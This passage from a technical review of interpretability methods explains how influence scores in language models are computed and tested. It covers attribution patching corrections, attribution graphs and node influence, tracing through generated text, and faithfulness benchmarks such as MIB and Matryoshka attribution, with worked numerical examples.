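RelP did better than attribution patching in every comparison except attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. For feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with measured effects rose from 0.01 to 0.96, but this may partly reflect how badly attribution patching estimates effects in the first feed-forward block, since one extreme value can ruin a correlation. RelP was also clearly better in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, but its estimates there were only moderately correlated with the measured effects.

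Another drawback is that researchers have to choose rules to suit each architecture. Sundararajan and colleagues had already objected that relevance propagation can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function in different ways. Even so, *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) uses the modified gradients to choose which neurons to intervene on.

### Estimating the error itself

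We can also keep the original estimate and approximate its error. If $\delta$ is the change in an activation vector, the next term of the Taylor approximation is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where the matrix $H$ describes how the slopes change. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) computes this term and divides its size by that of the original estimate. A ratio near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

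In GPT-2, this check flagged head 11 in layer 4, which helps detect repeated names. The head ranked 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also found that most of the curvature came from the rest of the network. The nonlinear function right next to a neuron predicted the curvature poorly, with a correlation of 0.04. Correcting for a single nonlinear step, as AtP\* does for the softmax, can therefore leave much of the error.

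The correction adds nothing for C in our example, because both the slope and the curvature are zero at 6. Splitting the change into several smaller steps would help but would take more computation. Even without these steps, the correction needs two backward passes for each head, while patching the head takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect. Patching therefore seems the better choice for checking a short list of heads.

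*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses exact patches of some neurons to correct the estimates for the others. It reports that the errors on a single prompt tend to have the same sign. The method therefore patches a small sample of neurons, takes the median error and adds it to every unchecked estimate. The sample has to be representative, because the errors of the largest estimates don't predict the other errors well. The remaining runs are used to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. In models with up to 32 billion parameters, this reduced the average error by 11% to 26% compared with using the same time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates.

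### Layers and denoising steps in diffusion models

Diffusion language models start with a masked stretch of text and fill it in over a series of denoising steps, rather than writing from left to right. An attribution method can therefore identify the step at which a token mattered as well as the layer. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, October 2026) extended layer integrated gradients to do this.

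At each denoising step, the target is based on the log probabilities of the tokens the model has filled in so far. The baseline comes from a run with the prompt masked and those tokens left in place. At a given layer, the method integrates the gradients between the two runs, multiplies them by the difference in activations, and sums the products over each token's vector. Repeating this for each layer gives a separate token-by-layer grid for every step.

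At any one step, the scores in each layer add up to the prompt's total effect on the target. That total is measured, but each token's share depends on the integration path, as with any use of integrated gradients.

Aswal and Hudelot tested the method on a 24-layer model with 355 million parameters. One task asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and the model answered "Yes" far too often. They wanted to know whether its "Yes" and "No" answers drew on the prompt at different depths. Signed totals are the same for every layer, so the researchers added up the absolute scores of the prompt tokens instead. The average depth was just above layer 7 for both answers, which is evidence against a difference. However, this isn't necessarily the depth where the model uses the prompt, because an absolute total can also fall with depth when opposing scores cancel less or when information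 has moved out of the prompt's columns.

In one example about the word "channel", the score for "France" was negative in the lowest layers and positive by the middle of the model. Aswal and Hudelot interpret the negative score as early evidence against a shared meaning, and the change to positive as later layers overriding that evidence. Alternatively, attention may have mixed other words into the "France" column by the middle layers.

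## How is influence traced through intermediate features?

A gradient-based score sums all the routes by which an activation affects the output. It can show that a cell in the "France" column matters for "Paris", but not what happens to the information on the way. An attribution graph separates these routes. Its nodes are mostly the features active on one prompt, and its arrows, called edges, show how much each feature contributed to later features and to the logits.

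In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues set out the current version of the method, which builds on earlier transcoder work. They also defined node influence, which adds up a feature's influence along all its routes to the output. They mainly tested the method on an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both from Anthropic.

### Building the graph

In an ordinary transformer, we can't say exactly how much of one feature's activation came from another, because there are nonlinear steps in between. For a single prompt, four changes to the model make each step from feature to feature linear:

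1. Replace every feed-forward block with transcoder features. Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several layers.
2. Hold all attention weights at their values from the actual run. Each head then copies a fixed share of whatever is at each position.
3. Hold the normalisation factors at their values from the same run.
4. At every layer and position, add an error term equal to the block's true output minus the transcoders' reconstruction of it.

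On this prompt, the resulting model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original. The error terms guarantee this, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way. Without the error terms and the frozen values, the match is much looser. With 10 million features, the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. (The researchers tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases don't inflate the figure.)

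The graph has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the input tokens, the active features at each position, the error terms, and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a feature $s$ to a later node $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is a weight that stays fixed for this prompt. The weight covers every linear route from the vectors that $s$ writes to the vector that $t$ reads, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The edges entering a feature add up to its activation, provided the sum is above the feature's threshold.

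An edge is therefore a gradient × activation score, except that the target can be an intermediate feature and the gradient stops at all other features on the way. One backward pass from a target gives all its incoming edges. To limit the number of passes, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traced back from only the 7,500 most influential features and re-estimated their influence as the graph grew.

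### Adding up the paths

A feature with no edge to the output can still matter by activating another feature that has one. Node influence takes such paths into account in four steps:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge.
2. Divide each edge by the total entering its target, so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. Let $A[j,i]$ be the result for the edge from $i$ to $j$.
3. Multiply the edges along each path to get its strength, and add up the paths of every length. The matrix $A$ covers paths of one step, $A^2$ paths of two steps, and so on:

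$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

4. Weight the result by the probability $p_j$ of each output token $j$:

$$\text{influence}(i) = \sum_j p_j\, B[j,i]$$

(The pseudocode in *Circuit Tracing* multiplies $B$ by the probabilities without transposing it first, which would give every feature an influence of zero. The formula above follows the paper's text.)

An invented graph has three features, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and one output token, whose probability we take as 1. Feature $h$ sends 1 to $g$. Feature $f$ sends 3 to $g$ and 1 to the output, and $g$ sends 3 to the output. The inputs to $g$ total 4, so step 2 turns them into 0.25 from $h$ and 0.75 from $f$. The inputs to the output also total 4 and become 0.25 from $f$ and 0.75 from $g$.

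| Feature | Activation | Direct edge to output | Sum over paths | Node influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 20 | 0 | 0.25 × 0.75 | 0.19 |
| f | 2 | 1 | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 | 0.81 |
| g | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Although $h$ is the most active feature, it has the least influence because each unit of its activation adds only 0.05 to $g$. Each unit of $f$'s activation adds 1.5, so $f$ has the most influence despite being the least active. Ranking by direct edges alone puts $g$ first because it leaves out $f$'s effect through $g$.

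We can check these numbers by removing $f$. This lowers the output by 1 directly, and $g$ falls from 4 to 1, which lowers the output by another 2.25. The total loss is 3.25 out of 4, or 81%. The match is exact only because every edge is positive and $g$ stays above its threshold. The three influences add up to more than 1 because the path from $f$ through $g$ counts toward the influence of both features.

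With more than one output token, the probabilities can change the ranking. Suppose the token above has a probability of 0.6, and a second token has the other 0.4 and gets all its input from $g$. Then $g$'s influence rises to 0.85 and $f$'s falls to 0.79.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source implementation, traces the ten most likely tokens by default, or fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability. Features that favour city names in general can therefore have high influence scores on the France prompt. To explain why the model prefers "Paris" to "Rome", a user can instead trace the difference between the two logits.

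### Pruning and reading a graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph before studying it. The usual rule keeps the smallest set of top-ranked nodes that accounts for 80% of the total influence. It then prunes the edges the same way with a 98% threshold, scoring each edge by its normalised weight times the influence of its target. According to Ameisen and colleagues, this typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, while the graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. In our example, $f$ and $g$ account for 89% of the total, so the rule drops $h$ even though it is the most active feature.

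The choice of threshold matters a lot. For a prompt in which the 18-layer model completes an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report these graph sizes:

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from nodes in the graph rather than from error terms or pruned nodes, with more weight on the inputs of influential nodes.

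The usual viewer arranges the nodes in the same grid as a heat map. Clicking on a feature shows its strongest incoming and outgoing edges, the texts on which it is most active, and the output tokens it promotes. Users can pin nodes and group those with similar roles. For example, when the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three separate features responded to "Digital", but only the word's initial D was relevant to the completion.

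Reading activation and influence side by side helps to separate what is present from what the output depends on:

| | High influence | Low influence |
|---|---|---|
| High activation | The concept is clearly present, and strong paths lead from it to the output | The concept is clearly present, but its paths to this output are weak |
| Low activation | Large weights amplify a weak response, so check what the feature responds to at this strength | Usually safe to ignore |

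"High activation" here means high compared with the same feature's maximum, for the reasons given in the section on activation size. The advice for the lower left cell is based on a finding by Ameisen and colleagues that features often respond to unrelated things when their activation is small. We can compare influence between features only within one graph, because it is a share of that graph's total.

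Some tools instead give cumulative influence, which *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines as the running total of influence over features ranked from most to least influential. A lower value therefore means a more influential feature. In our example, $f$ has a cumulative influence of 0.46 and $h$ has 1.0, so anyone who mistakes these values for ordinary influence will reverse the ranking.

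A graph is a hypothesis about the original model. Hanna and colleagues used circuit-tracer to test one on Gemma-2-2B, which correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". They multiplied these features' activations by −4 and added features for California at ten times their activation on a similar prompt about Oakland. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%.

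### Testing influence against ablation

To test whether influence scores are right in general, not just for a few hand-picked features, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how far the output probabilities moved. Node influence predicted these effects best, the direct edge to the output second best, and activation worst.

They also tested influence between pairs of features by ablating the earlier one and recording the relative change in the later one's activation. The average rank correlation between influence and measured effect was 0.72. Few pairs had high influence and no effect, or the reverse. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports comparable agreement in a related test on an image-generation model.

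The 0.72 is probably somewhat inflated. The researchers kept the attention weights frozen during the ablations, so a direct edge and the matching experiment rely on almost the same linear calculation. As they point out, such an experiment is nearly certain to confirm a direct edge. The more informative test is whether effects continue through further features as the graph predicts.

Friedman and Song (2026) provide some independent support in *Circuit-Diff*. They edited facts in Gemma-2-2B, for example moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and looked for features whose role in the graph changed. They then tested several rankings by changing the chosen features in the unedited model. When they changed one feature at a time, ranking by influence usually did better than their own method, while ranking by activation did no better than random choice. This comparison covered only eight edits, and changing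 a single feature rarely moved the logit much.

Changing the top 5% of features together had larger effects. Across 24 edits, the features chosen by their method raised the new answer's logit by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the most influential features. Both sets of features lowered the old answer's logit by about the same amount (42.4 and 41.3, respectively). These interventions multiplied activations by as much as −8, so the results don't estimate the effects of ordinary ablation.

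### What influence leaves out

Because influence is computed from absolute values, it doesn't show whether a feature supports or opposes the output. Suppose $u$ adds 3 to the output directly and also activates $v$, which subtracts 3. If there are no other inputs, the influence of $u$ is 1, the highest possible value, although removing $u$ wouldn't change the output. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, but then features that only suppress the answer have zero influence. The edges keep their signs, which are worth checking for any feature with high influence.

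Features that are inactive on the prompt are missing from the graph, even if their inactivity explains the answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. On a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are therefore off and have no node in the graph. The researchers found them by comparing this graph with one for a question about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

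Error terms are another gap. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path cannot be traced back past them. The replacement score measures the share of influence on the output that starts from input tokens rather than errors. If $f$ in our example were an input token and $h$ an error term, the replacement score would be 0.81 and the completeness 0.89. Completeness is more lenient because it counts each explained step, even on a path that starts from an error.

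The two scores can be far apart. On one patent-office prompt, a graph from cross-layer transcoders had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With ordinary transcoders, which write only to their own layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. In the worst cases, a graph explains almost nothing, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled letters. Nearly all the nodes above the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

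The replacement model may also use mechanisms that the original model doesn't. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to activations in the 18-layer model and its local replacement, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies then grew from layer to layer.

Cross-layer transcoders can also change the apparent location of a computation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from ordinary transcoders contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in layer 1 that write to many later layers. This makes graphs easier to read, but a node's row shows where the transcoder computes the feature, and the feature may have most of its effect in much later layers.

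Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe a related problem in their part of a multi-organisation review of attribution graphs. Other work suggests that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead show separate features for particular combinations of inputs, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen also note that each graph describes a single run, so it can show how a model added 57 and 39 but not how it adds in general.

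### Explaining where the heads attend

Because attention weights are frozen, a graph can show that a head carried information between two tokens but not why the head attended there. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph had strong edges from the first "Sally" to the output. These edges indicate that the model copied the name, but not how it found the right word to copy.

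Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this by dividing up the attention scores that go into a head's softmax. If we write the vector $x_q$ at the attending position and the vector $x_k$ at the position it may attend to as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

$$x_q W_{QK}\, x_k^\top = \sum_{m,n} a_m b_n \left(v_m W_{QK}\, v_n^\top\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

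Here $a_m$ and $b_n$ are the activations of features at the two positions, $v_m$ and $v_n$ are the vectors of those features, and $W_{QK}$ is the head's fixed matrix for comparing positions. Each term shows how much one pair of features raised or lowered the score.

We also need to know which heads carried a given edge. This is hard to compute with transcoders because an edge that spans many layers can pass through an enormous number of chains of heads. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers, so that each edge passes through at most one head at a time. The drawback is that edges through feed-forward blocks are no longer linear.

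For the Aunt Sally prompt, the attention scores of the relevant heads came from matches to a general search for names and a specific search for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the feature for aunt and uncle names at "Sally", but only from the calculation of attention scores in those heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

Another case shows how much a graph without attention can miss. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the features that led to the answer got strong input from rather similar features at "banana", but different attention heads carried it. One set attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and another set when it didn't. Shifting the colour input to these heads away from yellow and towards red changed the answer from "Yes"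 to "No".

Some parts of the computation remain unexplained. The softmax normalizes attention scores across positions, so a head may attend to one token because its scores for the others are low, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand. Kamath and colleagues found that, on a multiple-choice question, heads attended to the right option because of "correct answer" features there, but error terms prevented the researchers from tracing how the model had worked out which option was correct.

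Influence may be easier to trace if the model itself is changed. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer positions. The sparse version needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than the ordinary one to account for 90% of an average edge.

### Influence through generated text

Each of these graphs explains only one next token. In a long answer, each generated token becomes part of the input for the next, so a sentence in the prompt may affect the conclusion mainly through the reasoning in between. Scores for the prompt's direct effect on the conclusion leave out this indirect effect.

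Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, apply the same sum over paths to text. Their method, CAGE, treats every prompt and generated token as a node, or every sentence to save computation. An existing attribution method scores how much each earlier node affected each generated one. CAGE then sets negative scores to zero, scales the inputs to each generated node to sum to 1, and computes

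$$Y = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

which equals the matrix $B$ above. We can therefore reuse the three-feature example, with $f$ and $h$ as prompt sentences, $g$ as a step of reasoning and the output as the final answer. CAGE gives $f$ a score of 0.81 and $h$ a score of 0.19. Direct effects alone would give $f$ 0.25 and $h$ nothing, although the reasoning used both.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five underlying attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. One test used maths problems padded with irrelevant sentences and measured how many relevant sentences got a roughly equal share of the attribution. CAGE did better than direct scores in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%.

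The gain depended heavily on the underlying method. For Qwen 3 4B, coverage rose from 0.19 to 0.44 when the scores came from removing sentences one at a time, but for Qwen 3 8B with integrated gradients, it stayed at 0.58. In a second kind of test, the researchers deleted prompt sentences in order of their scores and tracked how quickly the original answer became less likely. CAGE did better in all 80 reported comparisons for the main models and datasets, by 11% to 16% on average.

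Like node influence, CAGE loses signs, so it can't identify a sentence that counted against the answer. Walker and Ewetz argue that negative scores would cancel and change sign unpredictably as they pass through the graph. FlashTrace, described in *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), also follows attribution back through generated tokens, but only for a limited number of steps.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the signs. It runs the model on the original prompt and on a masked version, with the same response in both runs. It then works backward using each operation's average slope between the two runs, rather than its slope at one point. The resulting token scores add up exactly to the change in the response's log probability.

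In a similar deletion test on Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace outperformed six other methods on 10 of 13 tasks. FlashTrace was better on the three tasks that required looking up several items at once. Liang and colleagues didn't compare DeltaTrace with CAGE, and the two methods measure somewhat different things. A DeltaTrace score covers a word's effect on the reasoning and the answer together, while CAGE can trace how a prompt sentence influenced the final answer through particular steps.

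## How well do influence scores predict the effects of interventions?

An influence score predicts how a model's output would change if someone changed an activation. Researchers test these predictions by running the interventions that the scores are meant to replace. They can change one unit at a time and compare each effect with the unit's score, or change many units together, in order of their scores, and measure the output. A method can do well on one test and badly on the other.

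### One unit at a time

The simplest check is to correlate the scores with the measured effects. Researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the two orderings, so a few extreme values can't dominate it.

In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) applied this check to long reasoning texts. They asked two models whether the writer of a post about an ethical dilemma was in the wrong, with and without a hint from the user that the writer was. They then held the response fixed and compared the next-token probabilities under the two prompts. A small trained network edited the residual stream at one middle layer, adding one vector per token, so that the model's predictions under one prompt would match its predictions under the other.

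Integrated gradients gave each edit a share of the resulting improvement. The researchers tested these shares by removing one edit at a time and rerunning the later layers. The table gives the median rank correlation across responses.

| Score | Gemma-4-E4B-it | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Size of the edit | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Relevance patching | 0.18 | 0.16 |

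Relevance patching did worse than simply measuring the edits, although it had predicted the effects of patching whole blocks well in several other models. How well a method predicts effects for one kind of unit is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do for another.

Each correlation covers only ten edits per response, the five with the largest scores and five random ones. This makes the task easier, because large scores are easier to tell from small ones than small ones are from each other. When the researchers included every token in ten sampled responses, the correlation was lower. They suspect this is because most scores are close to zero and noise determines their order. The scores are therefore useful for making a short list of tokens, but the order of the lower-scoring tokens means little.

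The short list did predict the effects of interventions in the original model, without the editing network. High scores clustered on the question and on filler tokens such as line breaks. Patching the activations at those tokens from one prompt into the other closed 16% of the gap between the two sets of predictions in Gemma and 19% in DeepSeek, much more than patching the same number of random tokens did.

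### Deleting or keeping the top tokens

Tests on groups of units usually produce a curve. For a deletion curve, we remove the highest-scoring unit, then the top two, and so on. If the ranking is good, the output degrades quickly. For a sufficiency curve, we keep only the top-scoring units, and a few are enough to preserve the output when the ranking is good.

The scores from Jantsch and colleagues in the section on direct contributions combined the two curves. Their own method, layer-wise target propagation, saves the activations from one forward pass on a single prompt. It then carries the unembedding vector of the correct next token backward through the layers in one pass. At each block, it uses a linear approximation to add the directions through which the block's input could raise that token's logit. An input token's score is the dot product of its embedding and the vector that reaches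 layer zero.

The table shows the average probability, in percent, that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct assigns to the correct token after the embeddings of the top tokens ("removed") or of all the others ("kept") are zeroed.

| Method | Factual recall: removed / kept | Reading comprehension: removed / kept | Film reviews: removed / kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 14.2 / 22.8 | 50.6 / 52.4 | 84.4 / 85.9 |
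| Gradient × activation | 12.6 / 21.3 | 34.1 / 63.2 | 82.7 / 84.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 9.9 / 24.5 | 17.9 / 79.5 | 81.3 / 92.4 |
| Average attention weight | 6.6 / 25.8 | 17.1 / 89.5 | 79.9 / 91.4 |
| Target propagation | 5.8 / 33.9 | 17.7 / 92.5 | 69.3 / 99.5 |

Target propagation has the best combined score on all three tasks, but on reading comprehension and factual recall it leads because of its results in the sufficiency test. In the deletion test, average attention is slightly better on reading comprehension, and the last layer's attention (5.3) is slightly better on factual recall. Gradient × activation is barely better than a random ranking except on reading comprehension.

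Randomly deleting words from the film reviews also has surprisingly little effect, probably because a review expresses its verdict many times. A small drop on these reviews therefore doesn't prove that a method chose the wrong words.

### The faithfulness curve

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark applies the sufficiency test to components inside the model. In Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the kept part of the model is a circuit, a set of components and the connections between them. Everything outside the circuit gets its value from a matched counterfactual prompt. Let $m$ be the average logit difference between the correct answer and the answer to the counterfactual prompt. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

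$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced. A value of 0 means that the circuit preserves none of the model's preference for the correct answer, and 1 means that it preserves all of it. The value exceeds 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the answer, such as the negative name mover in the indirect-object task.

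The benchmark measures $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to 100%. Plotting $f$ against the fraction kept, $k$, gives the faithfulness curve, and two areas summarise it:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. The two can disagree, as in this invented example with four sizes:

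| Method | 0% kept | 20% kept | 50% kept | 100% kept | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.21 | 0.41 |
| Y | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

Method X finds the components that push toward the answer, and method Y finds a circuit that behaves like the model. CPR is useful for finding what promotes a behaviour, and CMD for trying to explain everything the model does on the task.

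### The 2025 ranking

Mueller and colleagues compared methods on GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks were indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. These are some of the CMD results, where lower is better:

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Qwen | Arithmetic, Llama | Colour questions, Qwen | Hard science questions, Llama |
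|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.36 | – |
| Attribution patching, connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| The same with integrated gradients (blended inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
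| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.20 | – |

Integrated gradients with blended inputs did best on average on both area scores. Information flow routes, which compare the vectors that components write and read without any intervention, usually beat a random ranking but not the gradient methods. Selecting whole components did poorly, partly because the benchmark counts all of a kept component's outgoing connections toward size.

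Oddly, exact patching, which the gradient methods only approximate, came first on one task but far behind on others. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit and measured how often each method ranked a connection in the circuit above one outside it. Exact patching scored 0.28, below the random control at 0.44, while the best gradient method reached 0.81.

Exact patching is slow, so the researchers ran it on fewer examples, which may explain some of this result. It also measures the effect of replacing each connection while all the others stay intact, whereas the benchmark replaces many at once. Ranking by these individual effects will therefore put redundant heads at the bottom, even if every effect is measured perfectly.

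*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry that averaged three gradient-based scores with a learned mask. Its CPR on GPT-2's indirect-object task was 2.43, better than the 1.85 for integrated gradients with blended inputs. Another entry recomputed the scores on resampled prompts and discarded connections whose scores kept changing sign. Its CMD was very low on most tasks, but 0.45 on Llama's colour questions, where integrated gradients alone had 0.14.

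### Learning the order directly

If the test is to keep the top $k$ units and replace the rest, we can train the scores to pass it. Earlier mask-learning methods did this with a penalty on the number of units kept, which required careful tuning and a new training run for each size. Matryoshka attribution, which Arora and colleagues introduced in September 2026, learns one ordering for all sizes. The model's weights stay frozen, every unit starts with a score $s_i = 0$, and each training step goes as follows:

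1. Draw a prompt pair and a random budget $k$ between 1 and the number of units minus 1.
2. Give each unit a mask value $\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k)$, where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and the shift $c_k$ makes the mask values add up to $k$.
3. Run the model with each unit set to $\alpha_i$ times the value it computes plus $(1-\alpha_i)$ times its value on the counterfactual prompt.
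4. Compute the loss, here the negative of the logit difference, and adjust the scores by gradient descent to reduce it.

For example, four units with scores of 2, 0, 0 and −2 get mask values of 0.88, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.12 at a budget of 2. At a budget of 1, they get 0.62, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.03. A larger budget raises every mask value, so smaller selections nest inside larger ones. The name refers to this nesting, which resembles that of Russian dolls.

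The method is closely related to the gradient scores. The gradient of the loss $\ell$ with respect to a score is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_i} = \alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)\,(g_i - \bar g)$$

where $g_i$ is gradient × activation for unit $i$, computed on the loss in the partly masked run, and $\bar g$ is a weighted average over all units. The factor $\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)$ is largest at 0.5, so training concentrates on units near the cutoff.

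At the first step all the scores are zero, so every mask has the same value $t$, the budget divided by the number of units. Averaging over random budgets therefore averages over a path from the counterfactual run to the original one. Arora and colleagues prove that the expected scores after one step of plain gradient descent are integrated gradients, weighted by $6t(1-t)$ along the path, minus their average (up to an error that shrinks as the number of units grows). Later steps go beyond integrated gradients because the model computes each slope with low-scoring units already mostly replaced, as they will be in the test.

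The experimental results are consistent with the algebra. Without learning, the method had an average CPR of 1.33 for whole components, about the same as integrated gradients with ten steps (1.30). With learning, it reached 2.06 after only 500 backward passes. On the benchmark's leaderboard, the version that scores connections averaged 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

### What a score of 5.6 means

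CPR is an average of $f$ over circuit sizes, so a score of 5.6 means that, on average, the circuits favour the correct answer 5.6 times as strongly as the full model does. This is an impressive optimisation result, but circuits that exaggerate the model's preference this much are hardly faithful copies of it.

Arora and colleagues themselves criticise the score for having no upper limit and for giving most of its weight to large circuits. Half of the area lies at circuit sizes between 50% and 100% of the units, and less than 1% lies at sizes below 1%. Even a random order scores about 0.25, because faithfulness rises from around 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to the whole model.

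They propose a second measure, compactness. It records how often the kept units still give the correct answer a higher logit than the counterfactual one, and averages this over the logarithm of circuit size. It can't exceed 1, and going from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as going from 1% to 10%. These are the averages for whole components over the benchmark's 12 combinations of task and model:

| Method | CPR | Compactness |
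|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Relevance patching | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Mask learned with a fixed size penalty | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Matryoshka attribution is barely ahead of integrated gradients on compactness. For connections, the standard version has a lower average compactness than integrated gradients (0.83 compared with 0.93), although its CPR is four times as high. A variant that draws small budgets more often and uses plain gradient descent reaches a compactness of 0.94 while keeping a CPR of 5.89, so the method can do well on both measures if the training favours small circuits.

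CPR also depends on the training loss. On ten tasks, training to maximize the logit difference gave an average CPR of 1.67, while training to match the full model gave 0.96, both with a compactness of 0.52. Much of the difference in CPR therefore reflects the choice of training objective rather than how well the method finds the units that determine the answer.

### Neurons against learned features

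Better attribution also changed how sparse autoencoder features compare with neurons. Researchers had generally found that circuits made of features were much smaller than those made of neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced much of this gap to two choices in the earlier work.

They used Llama 3.1 8B and sentences such as "The athlete that the managers…", where the verb has to agree with the right noun. They scored the units on 300 prompt pairs, kept the highest-scoring ones, set the rest to their average values and measured faithfulness on 40 new pairs. They also ran the reverse test, replacing only the highest-scoring units, which should destroy the preference for the correct verb.

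Earlier comparisons treated the coordinates of a feed-forward block's output vector as its "neurons". Using the activations inside the block instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. This makes sense because the nonlinear function acts on each inner activation separately, while the architecture doesn't single out the axes of the output vector. Replacing integrated gradients with relevance patching closed the remaining gap between neurons and features. About 200 neurons, counting the same neuron at different tokens separately, were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests.

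Another part of the benchmark supports the same conclusion. Mueller and colleagues tested how well different units isolate a single variable, such as the answer the model has chosen. On the easier science questions, swapping selected plain coordinates between prompts changed Gemma-2's output as predicted 82% of the time on average across layers, compared with 70% for sparse autoencoder features.

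These results come from tasks with simple templates and known answers, so they don't conflict with the earlier evidence that learned features are much better at detecting rare phrases. Arora, Wu and colleagues' claim that relevance patching is also the best method on the benchmark is more doubtful. The Matryoshka paper, which has the same first author, ranks relevance patching well below integrated gradients for whole components, as the table above shows.

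### An impossibility theorem

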